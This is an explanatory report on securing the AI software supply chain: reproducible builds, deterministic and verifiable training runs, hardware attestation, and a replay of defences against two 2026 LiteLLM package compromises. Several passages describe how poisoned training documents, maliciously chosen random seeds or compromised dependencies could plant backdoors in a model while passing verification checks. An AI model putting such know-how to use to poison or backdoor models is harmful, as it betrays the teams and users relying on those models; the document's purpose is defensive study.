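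David A. Wheeler's reply, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler from a different origin. Write S for the source code of the suspect compiler, A for its existing binary, T for the second compiler, and X(S) for the program that compiler X produces from S. The test has two steps:

B₁ = T(S)

B₂ = B₁(S)

The investigator compares B₂ with A. B₁ won't match A, because T generates different machine instructions. But if A has no backdoor, A and B₁ are both faithful builds of S, so they should produce identical output from the same input. If A reproduces itself when it compiles S (A = A(S)), then B₂ should equal A bit for bit. A hidden backdoor in A would break the match, unless T contained a backdoor that affected S in the same way.

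The second compiler, T, only has to be free of that particular attack, not trustworthy in general. The test also requires a repeatable build and the suspect compiler's source code, S, which T must be able to compile. Wheeler's 2009 dissertation demonstrated the method on GCC, a major open-source compiler, using Intel's compiler as T. Outsiders can't apply it to a closed compiler because they don't have S, which supports *ImpNet*'s advice to avoid such compilers.

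A weaker version of the same idea is useful for ordinary packages. If two versions of a build tool produce equivalent packages, neither version is likely to have inserted something on its own. Dietrich and White list this as a benefit of allowing harmless differences, but point out that users then also have to trust the comparison tool.

### How much of the AI software stack can be rebuilt

Debian is close to the best case for reproducible builds. More than nine in ten packages in its testing version come out identical when built twice under deliberately different conditions. Debian also uses its own machines to build the packages it distributes, and it records the build environment so that rebuilders don't have to guess it.

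The figures for Python are much lower. Dietrich and White tried to rebuild 10,449 releases of popular packages that contain only Python code, which should be the easiest kind to rebuild. Oracle's Macaron produced a wheel for 68.0% of them, and Google's OSS Rebuild for 56.5%. Only 15.4% of Macaron's wheels and 19.1% of OSS Rebuild's were bit-for-bit identical to the published ones, so each tool exactly reproduced about one in ten of all the releases.

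More rebuilds match when harmless differences are ignored. Daleq4py showed that 3,588 of Macaron's rebuilds and 4,374 of OSS Rebuild's were equivalent to the published wheels, or 34% and 42% of all the releases. Solarin and colleagues got a similar result with their own tool and a looser comparison. Of the PyPI packages without attestations, they could rebuild 49.1%, and 64.6% of those rebuilds matched, so about 32% matched overall. They left out packages with no public repository to rebuild from, so the true rate is probably lower.

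OSS Rebuild, which Google announced in July 2025, is also a public service. According to Google's description, quoted in Willison (2025), the service infers how a package was built, rebuilds it, removes unstable details such as compression settings, and compares the result with the published file. If they match, Google publishes the build instructions and its own attestation. According to Slashdot's *Google Launches OSS Rebuild*, these attestations cover thousands of packages and meet SLSA Level 3, and maintainers don't have to do anything.

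OSS Rebuild covers only the most popular packages on PyPI, npm and Crates.io, the registry for the Rust language. When Solarin and colleagues ran it on 600 packages from these registries, it verified 26%, compared with 55% for their own tool. They ran only one version and say they may have missed features that need more expertise, so Google may get better results. In Dietrich and White's tests, OSS Rebuild also failed on LiteLLM 1.83.13, a package used by AI teams, because it didn't support that release's build tool.

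Compiled packages are the largest gap. Dietrich and White excluded 1,731 releases with compiled parts because neither tool builds them. This group would include PyTorch. Solarin and colleagues tried compiled packages but verified them far less often than pure-Python packages, because the output depends on the compiler, its settings and the type of machine.

PyTorch's source is public, so a well-equipped team could fix the build environment, compile it in two places and compare the results. But the GPU version also uses NVIDIA's CUDA libraries, including closed-source ones for matrix multiplication and neural-network operations. A rebuild would use these as precompiled files and, at most, check their hashes. If one of them contained a backdoor, both copies of PyTorch would use it and the builds would still match. NVIDIA has published the source of the part of its driver that runs inside the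 Linux kernel, but the rest of the driver and the GPU's firmware remain closed.

SLSA describes two ways to verify closed software like this. The owner could give several independent rebuilders access to the source, which many companies would refuse, or set up its own independent build systems, which would probably cost too much. For the lowest layers of the example cluster, the team has to rely on NVIDIA's signatures.

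A successful rebuild also helps users only if somebody acts on the result. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* observes that very few independent verifiers exist, even for reproducible software such as the Chromium browser. Users benefit when package managers warn about, or refuse to install, packages that nobody could reproduce. The verifiers also have to be independent in practice. SLSA warns that if they all run the same rebuilding software, an attacker who finds one flaw in it could compromise them all.

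### What rebuilding costs

The engineering time required depends on who does the work. A fix in a shared tool, such as the change to pip's file permissions, can help thousands of projects. An individual project may only need to pin its build tools and move custom release steps into the standard build. Solarin and colleagues found that the build tool affects reproducibility far more than a package's size or popularity does. On PyPI, packages built with hatchling, a modern build tool, were often reproducible with little adjustment, while those built through older setup scripts rarely were.

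Simple packages take little machine time to rebuild. Dietrich and White's experiment took about 24 days on a single 12-core computer, or less than two minutes per attempt, and used 1.8 terabytes of storage. At that rate, one tool could attempt the example team's 180 packages in about five hours. Recompiling PyTorch or other large GPU packages would take much longer.

Investigating mismatches is the larger task. Solarin and colleagues spent 30 to 60 minutes on each package they examined by hand. The following estimates assume that the team's packages behave like Dietrich and White's sample, which is optimistic because many AI packages contain compiled code. OSS Rebuild would produce about 102 wheels, of which about 82 wouldn't match exactly, and explaining those mismatches would take 41 to 82 hours. Daleq4py would leave about 27 to explain, which would take 13 to 27 hours. The 42 updates a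 week in the earlier example would add another three to six hours weekly.

Rerunning a project's own release pipeline doesn't avoid this work. Solarin and colleagues tried it on 210 packages and improved the result for only five. Even packages that had been easy to reproduce failed to build in about nine out of ten attempts.

Too many false alarms also make the check less effective, because engineers stop reading them. Ignoring harmless differences reduces the number of alarms, but a badly chosen rule could hide an attack. For example, Solarin and colleagues' looser comparison allows differences in METADATA, the file in which a Python package lists its dependencies, so a package could in principle pass even if the published copy lists an additional, malicious dependency. They therefore treat such a match as evidence that the package came from its source, not as proof that every ignored difference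 is safe. Daleq4py does compare the dependencies, but people checked its rules by hand, and nobody has formally proved them safe.

A team can most easily rebuild the software it builds itself. It already knows which source, tools and commands went into its training container, while most rebuilds of other people's packages fail at reconstructing these details. The team can build the container on two separately managed systems and compare the digests before training starts.

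## Can a training run itself be reproduced and checked?

A team can treat training as a build whose output is the weights, and check it by running all or part of it again. In small tests, two runs on the same type of GPU can now produce weights that match bit for bit, with almost no loss of speed. Getting matching weights from different types of GPU can more than double the training time. A processor with a protected area can instead sign a record of the run so that nobody has to repeat it, but users then have to trust the processor. None of these checks shows whether the training data was poisoned.

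### Everything the second run has to copy

Repeating the example team's run requires the same inputs. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists these as the training code, the dataset, the settings, the random numbers drawn during training, the software and the hardware. The team's signed manifest already fixes the data, and the digest of the team's container fixes most of the software. The manifest also has to record the base model's digest, the order of the documents, the random seed (the number from which a program generates all its random numbers), the type and number of GPUs, and the GPU driver, which is outside the container.

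Hatta describes earlier work in which Chen and colleagues reproduced six open-source models and one commercial model exactly. They recorded and replayed the random choices in training and patched the operations whose results varied between runs. Without such measures, two runs with the same code, data and seed usually produce different weights.

### Why identical runs give different weights

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, a paper on faster deterministic training, give an example with three numbers in the common 32-bit format:

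(10⁸ + 10⁻⁶) − 10⁸ = 0

(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁶

Near 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, so in the first line the computer rounds the millionth away before it subtracts. In the second line, the large numbers cancel first, so the millionth is kept.

A GPU splits a large sum between many small processors. In the fastest programs, each processor adds its share to the total as soon as it finishes, and the order of finishing varies from run to run. This mostly affects the backward pass, the half of each training step that works out how to change the weights. When Qiang and colleagues ran the same backward pass ten times, the largest difference in any one gradient averaged between 0.00024 and 0.00049, depending on the type of attention. (A gradient is the number that says how far and in which direction to move a weight.)

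Small differences build up over many steps. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) reports that 1,000 short training runs of a small graph network all ended with different weights. Performance can also vary noticeably. In *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, Morin and Willetts (2020) trained image classifiers repeatedly with fixed seeds, and the spread in test accuracy was still about 74% of the spread with different seeds.

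Changing the hardware changes the sums even if every program runs in a fixed order. GPU types differ in their number of processors and amount of fast memory, so they divide the same calculation differently. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software, seed and deterministic settings. Runs matched only when they used the same type of GPU.

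Restarts are another problem, because long runs stop when hardware fails. To continue exactly, the team has to restore the weights, the running averages that the optimiser keeps, the state of the random number generator and the position in the data. If the run resumes on fewer GPUs, they split the sums differently and the weights drift from those of an uninterrupted run. Anyone repeating the run would have to make the same change at the same step.

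Reinforcement learning is even harder to repeat, because the model trains on answers it has just generated, so a second run has to generate the same ones. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical outputs when the GPU model, the software, the number format and the division of the model between GPUs stayed fixed. Changing the number of requests the GPU processed together could alter an output, but changing the content of the other requests never did. A trainer could avoid the problem by saving the generated answers and treating them as data, but a checker would then need separate evidence that the model wrote them.

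### What determinism costs

Forcing training to produce the same result every time used to make it much slower. In the 2024 experiments with the small graph network, a deterministic run took 0.48 seconds, about 2.7 times as long as an ordinary run, which took 0.18 seconds.

Recent work concentrates on attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others. According to Qiang and colleagues, most other operations in large-scale training can run in a fixed order with little loss of speed. FlashAttention-3, a widely used program for attention, has a deterministic mode in which processors add to the total in a fixed order, so some have to wait. This can cut the speed of the backward pass by up to 37.9%. The researchers rearranged the work so that fewer processors sit idle, which made the deterministic pass up to 1.28 times as fast. The average gain for a whole block of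 a model, which includes more than attention, was about 5%.

Achanta (2026), in *FoldAttention*, gets rid of the waiting. Before the addition starts, every processor works out the same scale α, multiplies its contribution g by it, and rounds to a whole number:

total = (1/α) × Σ round(α × g)

If the contributions are 0.314, −0.112 and 0.226 and α is 100, scaling and rounding turns them into 31, −11 and 23. These add up to 43 in any order, so the total is always 0.43. The exact answer is 0.428. The real program uses a much finer scale, which it calculates so that the total can't exceed the largest whole number the GPU can store.

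In Achanta's tests, the deterministic modes of FlashAttention-3 and its successor, FlashAttention-4, took 24% and 19% longer than their ordinary modes. With the new method, the time for a full training step of a 1-billion-parameter language model was within 0.5% of the time with the nondeterministic programs. Three training runs of 2,000 steps ended with bit-identical weights, and the models were about as accurate as those trained with other programs. The paper is a preprint by a single author, and its tests used one H100 GPU, so they don't cover sums computed across many GPUs.

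Evidence from large clusters is less precise. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the AI company DeepSeek, describes deterministic programs for training at that scale. For example, each processor gets its own storage for partial sums, which the GPU then adds up in a fixed order. The company reports "minimal performance overhead" but gives no figure. It built the programs for debugging, because engineers can trace a sudden jump in the loss more easily if they can reproduce it. A team that adopts determinism for debugging can also use it for security checks.

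### Checking without an exact match

Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, was designed for runs that don't repeat exactly. The trainer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. A verifier reruns the stretches in which the weights changed most, on the assumption that honest training changes them only slightly at a time. The verifier accepts the run if the results are close enough to the saved checkpoints.

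The verifier has to tolerate ordinary GPU variation, which gives a dishonest trainer room to cheat. Srivastava and colleagues cite three later papers that forged such proofs or showed that the method could fail to verify training correctly. The rule for choosing which stretches of training to check may also be a weakness, since a trainer who knows it could spread the tampering over many small changes. The method also assumes a trusted verifier and needs a lot of storage. To compare the weights at every step of training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the trainer would have to store 2.78 gigabytes per step.

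In 2023 Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a different test, proof-of-training-data. The trainer again shares checkpoints, but the verifier looks for signs that each one has memorised its most recent training data. If the trainer claims to have used certain documents and the next checkpoint shows no sign of memorising them, the claim is probably false. According to Srivastava and colleagues, this procedure resists several known attacks on proof-of-learning. But it works only for supervised learning, and it depends on models briefly overfitting to recent data, which they may not always do.

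A memory test is better at catching a trainer who skipped or replaced much of the dataset than one who added a few documents. The verifier can test for documents on the declared list, but doesn't know which undeclared documents to look for. Secretly adding 250 poisoned documents would barely change the model's memory of the declared documents.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) concludes that neither method offers rigorous guarantees and that both may suit only low-value tasks. An exact comparison removes the need to decide how much difference to allow, but if the trainer and the checker use different GPUs, they must first make those GPUs produce identical results.

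### Recording how numbers were rounded

Srivastava and colleagues get the same results from different GPUs by calculating in 64-bit numbers and rounding to 32 bits after each layer of the model. Before rounding, the results usually differ only in the last few digits, and rounding removes those digits. The method fails when a result falls near the boundary between rounding up and rounding down. For example, if one GPU gets 2.4999 and another gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3, which increases the difference from 0.0002 to 1.

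The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded the results near a boundary. An auditor who repeats the run follows the log in those cases and gets the same numbers. Both also hash the weights at regular intervals and build a hash tree from those hashes, like the one for a signed dataset. If the two roots match, the audit is over. If they don't, the trainer and auditor compare hashes lower down the tree, halving the disputed stretch each time. With 1,024 checkpoints, ten such comparisons find the interval in which the runs first diverged. A judge can then repeat only that interval to find out who was wrong.

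The method gave identical weights for every pairing of the three GPU types. The largest model tested was GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, which the researchers fine-tuned on a small collection of Shakespeare. They also trained an image classifier with 23 million parameters from scratch. With the method, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor.

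The rounding log for GPT-2 took 18 to 20 megabytes per step. The fine-tuning run had about 2,150 steps, so the complete log would be around 40 gigabytes for a very small job. Almost none of the log is useful, because the auditor needed to correct only about 20 numbers per step, but the trainer can't predict which numbers those will be.

The client must trust that at least one auditor is honest, and the trainer must let that auditor see the weights and the data. A dishonest trainer could also write false entries in the log to steer the result. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the trainer can't plant a backdoor of its choice this way, because so few entries affect the auditor's numbers and the data and settings stay fixed. They leave a full analysis to future work.

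### Settling a dispute with one calculation

Arun and colleagues consider a client who lacks the resources to train a model even once. The client pays two or more companies to do the same training and accepts the results if they agree. If they disagree, the client or another referee uses a procedure called Verde to find out who is wrong. Most of the team works at Gensyn, a company building a network of rented GPUs.

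Suppose the run has 8,000 steps, and each company has saved 20 evenly spaced checkpoints. The companies send the referee hashes of their checkpoints, which narrow the dispute to 400 steps. Both companies rerun those 400 steps and save 20 new checkpoints, which narrow it to 20 steps. They then rerun those 20 to find the first step at which their results differ. Each company has repeated 420 steps, or about 5% of the run.

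In the second phase, the companies send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in that step, such as each matrix multiplication. The referee finds the first operation where the hashes differ, and can usually tell from the declared model or the earlier hashes which company is wrong. If the companies agree on the inputs but not the output, the referee performs that one operation. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

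Checking a training run by comparing results works only if honest companies with different GPUs get identical results. RepOps, a software library by Arun and colleagues, adds numbers in the same order on every GPU. In a matrix multiplication, it calculates many entries of the result in parallel but adds up the terms of each entry one after another. This avoids the need to store a rounding log, but the GPU can do less work at once.

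Training a 1-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model with RepOps took 67% longer on a 40 GB A100 GPU and 374% longer on a smaller T4. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters and was fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added parameters. RepOps made this fine-tuning take 126% longer. At that rate, two companies that each did the full run would together use about 4.5 times as much GPU time as one ordinary run.

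These comparisons understate the overhead for most users. RepOps works only with 32-bit numbers, but developers usually train large models in faster 16-bit formats. It also guarantees matching results only when each company uses a single GPU, which rules out most serious training.

The referee will accept an honest company's result unless every company is dishonest, in which case it will accept a wrong one. Even honest companies can produce the same tampered weights, without any dispute, if they install the same malicious package. The check is more useful to a client if the companies build their own software from source and use different data centres.

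A cryptographic proof from the trainer would remove the need for an honest second party, because anyone could check it. But such proofs are still far too slow for language models. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images for a model with 10 million parameters, whereas their own method took 6 seconds for a comparable step.

### Rerunning only a sample

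If the example team has a supply of identical GPUs, it can train deterministically and have someone else repeat randomly chosen parts of the run on the same type of machine. It then doesn't need RepOps or a rounding log.

Suppose the team divides its run into 1,000 segments of 2,000 documents each and publishes a hash of the checkpoint at the end of every segment. The checker chooses which segments to rerun only after all the hashes are published, because if the team knew the choice in advance, it could tamper with only the other segments. For each chosen segment, the checker gets the starting checkpoint, confirms its hash, repeats the training and compares the resulting hash with the published one. Each segment starts from the checkpoint that ended the previous one, so if the team changed the weights between segments, the hashes wouldn't match.

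If an attacker alters a of the N segments and the checker reruns m at random, the chance of rerunning at least one altered segment is

1 − C(N − a, m) / C(N, m),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n. For 1,000 segments, this gives the following chances.

| Altered segments | 50 reruns | 250 reruns | 500 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 25% | 50% |
| 10 | 40% | 94% | 99.9% |
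| 50 | 93% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Rerunning 50 segments adds about 5% to the compute used for training and will probably catch an attacker who tampers throughout the run. It is a poor defence against an attacker who alters only one segment, because the checker would have to rerun 950 segments to have a 95% chance of catching the change.

An attacker might need to tamper with only one segment, because a segment holds 2,000 documents and about 1,000 poisoned ones were enough in some of the fine-tuning experiments described earlier. Later training on clean data can weaken a backdoor, so an attacker who tampers with only one segment has good reason to choose the last. The checker should therefore always rerun the final few segments and choose the rest of the sample at random.

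As with software builds, a mismatch doesn't prove an attack, because a faulty GPU or an unrecorded restart can also cause a mismatch. Repeating the segment on a third machine will show which of the first two results was wrong, and the team then has to find out why.

Storage may limit the number of segments. For a model with 8 billion parameters stored as 32-bit numbers, the weights take up 32 gigabytes and the data kept by Adam, a common optimiser, takes up another 64. A thousand complete checkpoints would need 96 terabytes. The team could publish all 1,000 hashes but keep only every twentieth checkpoint, which needs 4.8 terabytes, and recreate the others when the checker asks for them. With LoRA, only the added parameters change, so the checkpoints would be much smaller. Hashing is less of a constraint, since Arun and colleagues hashed a checkpoint of this size in about 15 seconds. At that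 rate, all 1,000 would take just over four hours, and the hashing can run alongside the training.

### Letting the hardware vouch for the run

Sometimes a rerun is impossible because the data is confidential or nobody else can afford the computing time. Hardware attestation then replaces the rerun with a statement signed by the machine that did the training.

Atlas (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) runs the training program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor. It uses Intel's TDX, which isolates a whole virtual machine from the computer's operator. Before training starts, Atlas hashes the inputs and checks the hardware, firmware and software against expected values. It records changes to the weights and settings during the run, and at the end signs the record with a key created inside the protected area.

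The record also contains the hashes of the attestations for the run's inputs, so a user can trace the finished model back to the preparation of the data. A transparency log stores the records. A separate verification service checks the signatures, compares every hash with its expected value, and confirms that the stages ran in the right order.

This protects a running job against an operator who tampers with the machine's memory, which checking the inputs can't do. It also takes less computation than rerunning the job. Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas by fine-tuning the small language model BERT and a set of search-ranking models built on language models of about 2 billion parameters. Training took less than 8% longer in every test, though they describe the tests as preliminary. They also cite earlier work in which fine-tuning a Llama 2 model in two Intel environments added less than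 10% overhead.

Intel employs all three researchers, and users of Atlas have to trust Intel to have built the processor correctly. They also have to trust whoever runs the transparency and verification services. The threat model excludes physical attacks on the machine and side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing or power use. These exclusions matter if the user mainly distrusts the data centre's owner, whose staff have physical access to the machines. Srivastava and colleagues point out that an attacker who extracts the signing key from even one GPU with this kind of protection can break all the guarantees.

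Protection for GPUs, where most training happens, is less mature. Spoczynski and colleagues say that Atlas can secure data transfer between the main processor and the GPU, but that GPU attestation is still difficult to support. In a later paper, Spoczynski and Melara say their GPU system will gain hardware attestation only with TDX Connect, an Intel specification for extending the protected area to a GPU. Until then, an Atlas record is stronger evidence of what the team loaded onto its cluster than of what the GPUs did with it.

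The isolation keeps out the host's operator, but it doesn't restrain a malicious package that the team has installed inside the protected virtual machine. Atlas measures that package along with the rest of the software, so if the expected values include it, the record will be accurate and every check will pass.

### An exact copy of a poisoned model

Suppose 1,000 of the team's 2 million documents plant a backdoor. Two honest companies that train on the full dataset will produce identical weights with the same backdoor, and every checkpoint will match. A trusted processor would correctly certify that the declared program trained on the declared data. These checks would also pass if the backdoor was already in the base model, or if the malicious code was in the container that both companies use.

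An attacker could plant one of the undetectable backdoors described earlier just by controlling the random numbers. In the scheme by Srivastava and colleagues, the trainer passes the random numbers to the auditor, who copies them. If the trainer chose them maliciously, or chose a harmful order for the documents, the audit would reproduce the result exactly and miss the attack. The client can prevent both by setting the seed itself after the trainer has committed to the code and data, and by requiring the program to derive every random choice from that seed.

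A reproducible run is still useful after someone finds poisoned documents in the training data. The team knows the order in which the model saw the documents, so it can return to the last checkpoint before any poisoned ones appeared, remove them all and continue from there. If the first one appeared 70% of the way through the run, this saves about 70% of the work of retraining from the beginning.

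## What would each defence have done in the two LiteLLM attacks of 2026?

Pinning LiteLLM to an earlier version would have protected a team from both attacks, as would waiting a day before installing new versions. Signatures did not help in October because LiteLLM's own release pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version (LiteLLM, 2026). Judging from how the attacks worked, rebuilding the package from the public source code should have exposed the malware both times.

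LiteLLM is a Python library that connects applications to many language models, maintained by a company of the same name. Organisations also run it as a gateway, a shared server that holds their keys for many AI services, which makes it attractive to thieves. The library had more than 95 million downloads a month at the time of the March attack, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*.

### March: a stolen publishing credential

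The first attack started with Trivy, a security scanner from Aqua that many projects run automatically on their code. Aqua had disclosed an earlier attack on March 1 and then replaced its credentials over a few days, without revoking all the old ones at once. Help Net Security reported that Aqua thinks the attacker may have used a still-valid token to copy the new credentials. According to BoostSecurity Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026), on March 19 the criminal group TeamPCP published a poisoned Trivy release, version 0.69.4, and redirected 75 of the 76 tags of Trivy's GitHub action. A pipeline that referred to one of those 75 tags would have run the attackers' code the next time it started.

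LiteLLM's pipeline ran the Trivy scanner unpinned. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explain that every step of the pipeline shared one environment on CircleCI, a hosted build service. That environment also held permanent credentials for publishing to PyPI and to container registries, which they believe the attackers obtained through the compromised scanner. PyPI's administrators, as described earlier, blamed a movable reference to Trivy's GitHub action. That is hard to reconcile with a pipeline that ran entirely on CircleCI, but Trivy was unpinned on either account.

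On March 24 at 10:39 UTC the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7, and 13 minutes later they uploaded 1.82.8. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the evidence suggests that they bypassed the official pipeline and sent both versions straight to PyPI. Neither version had a matching tag or release on GitHub, as *The LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) points out.

The malware in 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway code. In 1.82.8, it also ran whenever Python started, which led to the attack's discovery. The malware launched a new Python process, which launched the malware again, until one user's machine ran out of memory, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. The user, FutureSearch research scientist Callum McMahon, traced the crash to LiteLLM and reported the attack. PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes.

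LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected. LiteLLM says this is because the image pins its dependencies and doesn't rely on the compromised PyPI packages. The second reason might have been enough by itself, which makes the image a weaker test of pinning.

### October: LiteLLM's own pipeline

*LiteLLM*, a report in the German trade magazine IT-Administrator, describes how LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March. Releases went through a private repository and Trusted Publishing, which replaces a stored upload password with short-lived credentials. LiteLLM signed its container images, and only one account, tied to a particular laptop in the office, could publish.

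The attacker got past all of this with a key that LiteLLM had forgotten to revoke. This account of events up to the release comes mainly from The Vanguard USA's (2026) report on LiteLLM's October 23 root-cause analysis, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*.

- May 27: A configuration file went into a public repository with the master key to a deployment of LiteLLM's experimental Agent Platform. The team noticed and flagged the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.
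- October 10: The attacker used the key to enter the platform and took a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. This gave the attacker control of every LiteLLM repository. The attacker then ran automated jobs that extracted similar tokens for two engineers.
- The week of October 21: LiteLLM relaxed the laptop rule so that any two engineers could trigger and approve a release. According to IT-Administrator, the company wanted two engineers to be able to send customers bug fixes every day.
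- October 21, before the release: The attacker switched off the protection on the main code and changed the release workflow. The workflow now took its source from Berri-AI/litellm, a lookalike of the real repository, BerriAI/litellm. The attacker used one stolen token to trigger the release and another to approve it.
- 11:39 UTC: Version 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI. Seven minutes later, several container tags pointed to malicious images.
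- 13:23 UTC: The package was gone from PyPI. Docker Hub, the main public registry for container images, served the malicious image until 14:20.

On the day of the attack, LiteLLM initially suspected instead that an intruder had entered an internal LiteLLM server through a recently patched flaw and found the tokens in the server's logs. Help Net Security reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sometimes put such tokens into text that LiteLLM recorded. LiteLLM later warned that parts of its early account were inaccurate or incomplete and made the October 23 analysis the definitive version.

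IT-Administrator's report relies on the early account, so its details about the altered workflow are less certain. But the lookalike repository also appears in the build records for the container image, which supports that detail.

### Downloads and victims

The Vanguard USA reported that the security company Wiz used data from the download tracker ClickPy to estimate that the October version was downloaded about 49,000 times. Wiz counted 101 minutes between upload and quarantine. LiteLLM normally has about 23 million downloads a week, or about 230,000 in 101 minutes. If that period was typical, the malicious version made up roughly a fifth of LiteLLM downloads. The rest were of other versions, probably largely because people had pinned them.

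There may be fewer victims than downloads, because one test server can fetch a package dozens of times a day, and security companies download suspicious packages to study them.

The March figures are less consistent. TechRadar's *Top LLM PyPl package compromised to steal user details* repeats a claim of up to 500,000 affected downloads and adds that the true number will probably never be known. The security company CloudSEK counted more than 2,500 exposed organisations and 434,000 potentially exposed pipelines, according to ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever*. CloudSEK stressed that exposure doesn't prove compromise.

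LiteLLM gets 95 million downloads a month, which averages about 88,000 every 40 minutes across all versions. One download can reach many pipelines through a company's cache, but the two largest figures still look too high as counts of installations. The 2,488 corporate domains that Hudson Rock identified are better evidence because they come from an archive of stolen data.

### Replaying the two attacks

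The table shows what each defence would have done for a team using LiteLLM. "Documented" means LiteLLM or an investigator reported the fact that determines the result. "Inferred" means the result follows from how the attack worked, but the accounts don't report a test of that defence.

| Defence | March: 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | October: 1.107.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pin to an earlier version | Keeps the malware out (documented) | Keeps the malware out (documented) |
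| Hash pin to an earlier version | Keeps the malware out (inferred) | Keeps the malware out (inferred) |
| One-day cooldown on packages | Keeps the malware out (inferred) | Keeps out the package, but not the container image (inferred) |
| Signature check | Nothing suitable to check (inferred) | Accepts the malware (signing documented, result inferred) |
| Provenance check for the expected repository | Rejects the malware, but also genuine versions (inferred) | Rejects the container image (lookalike documented, result inferred); result for the PyPI package unknown |
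| Rebuild from the public tag | No tag exists, which is a warning (missing tag documented, result inferred) | Exposes the added files (clean tag documented, result inferred) |

### Pins and cooldowns

In March, LiteLLM told users who had stayed on version 1.82.6 or earlier that they were safe, and in October it said the same about every version before 1.107.0. Some of the people at risk in March had never chosen LiteLLM but used agent frameworks and other tools that installed it as an unpinned indirect dependency. To be safe, they needed a lockfile that also covered indirect dependencies.

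Hash pins would have protected teams no better than version pins in either attack, because the attackers published new version numbers and left the old files alone. In March, the attackers could also have reached teams that had pinned only the version by adding a malicious file to 1.82.6, which PyPI still allowed. LiteLLM later checked the 20 most recent earlier releases on PyPI and found all of them clean.

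For containers, the type of pin mattered more. IT-Administrator says that LiteLLM had made its container tags unchangeable, but this can't have applied to "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable", because all three came to point to the malicious image. A team that followed "main-stable", expecting a well-tested version, would have received malware, which it could have avoided by pinning an earlier image's digest instead.

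The example team's risk depends on how often it accepts new versions. If it installed unpinned packages 40 times a day at random times, it had about a two in three chance of installing the March malware during the 40 minutes it was available. With a lockfile and one update a week, the chance was about 0.4%. The October package was available for 104 minutes, as in the earlier example, so the chance was about 95% with unpinned installs and 1% with a lockfile and weekly updates.

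A one-day cooldown would have removed even the small remaining risk from PyPI, provided the update tool applied it to LiteLLM. The two attacks give mixed evidence on whether cooldowns depend on other people getting hacked first. A user whose machine had crashed discovered the March malware. In October, several security companies spotted the attack within six minutes of publication, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026). The package stayed on PyPI for more than 90 minutes after that, so quick detection didn't protect people who installed new versions immediately.

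LiteLLM could also have used these defences on Trivy. If its pipeline had pinned the scanner to a hash, or the GitHub action to a commit hash, the poisoned version would not have run. Pinning to a version tag wouldn't have been reliable, because the attackers redirected nearly all the action's tags. A seven-day cooldown would have blocked Trivy 0.69.4, which the attackers published five days before they uploaded the LiteLLM packages. But a cooldown based on a version's original date could have missed an old tag that the attackers had redirected to new code.

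Dholakia and Jaff say that LiteLLM pinned all its GitHub Actions within days of the March attack and planned to add a cooldown. Neither measure could have stopped the October attacker, who controlled the repositories and could rewrite the release workflow, including the pins.

### Signatures and the name of the repository

In March, LiteLLM's users had little they could use to verify a release. The company began signing its container images with version 1.83.0-nightly, after the attack, and it was still moving to Trusted Publishing, which PyPI's attestations depend on. A team that required attestations would have rejected the malicious packages, but probably the genuine ones too. Signing would have made the attack harder if LiteLLM had started earlier and kept the signing key out of the shared environment. The attackers could have taken a key stored there along with the upload credentials.

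By October, LiteLLM had a signing key and recommended that users fetch the public key from one particular commit in the repository, so that an attacker couldn't substitute another key. This guards against forged signatures, but in October the pipeline put a genuine signature on the wrong software.

LiteLLM replaced the key on October 23 and switched to keyless signing in November, so it no longer stores a permanent key that an attacker could steal. But in October the attacker could get a valid signature just by running the pipeline, and keyless signing alone doesn't prevent that.

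Checking where the software came from is more promising. After the March attack, LiteLLM (2026) announced a plan to publish SLSA provenance with its releases to let users verify each release's origin. According to Help Net Security, the October build records for the container image listed Berri-AI/litellm as the source. A program that required an exact match to BerriAI/litellm would have rejected the image, though a person could easily have missed the extra hyphen.

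The accounts don't establish whether PyPI had an attestation for 1.107.0, or which repository it named. If there was one, it may have named LiteLLM's genuine release repository rather than the lookalike, because a PyPI attestation names the repository whose workflow uploaded the package. That was the genuine repository unless the attacker had also changed LiteLLM's Trusted Publishing settings.

The workflow could still have taken the code from somewhere else, much as freezegun's workflow built a different version from the one its attestation recorded. So a check of the publisher's identity would probably have accepted LiteLLM 1.107.0. To catch the lookalike, the team needed a record of which repository's code the workflow had built.

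LiteLLM's releases ran through a private repository, so a genuine attestation might have named a repository other than BerriAI/litellm. A team would have had to learn the correct name beforehand, for example from the attestations of several earlier versions, and investigate any change.

### A rebuild from the public source

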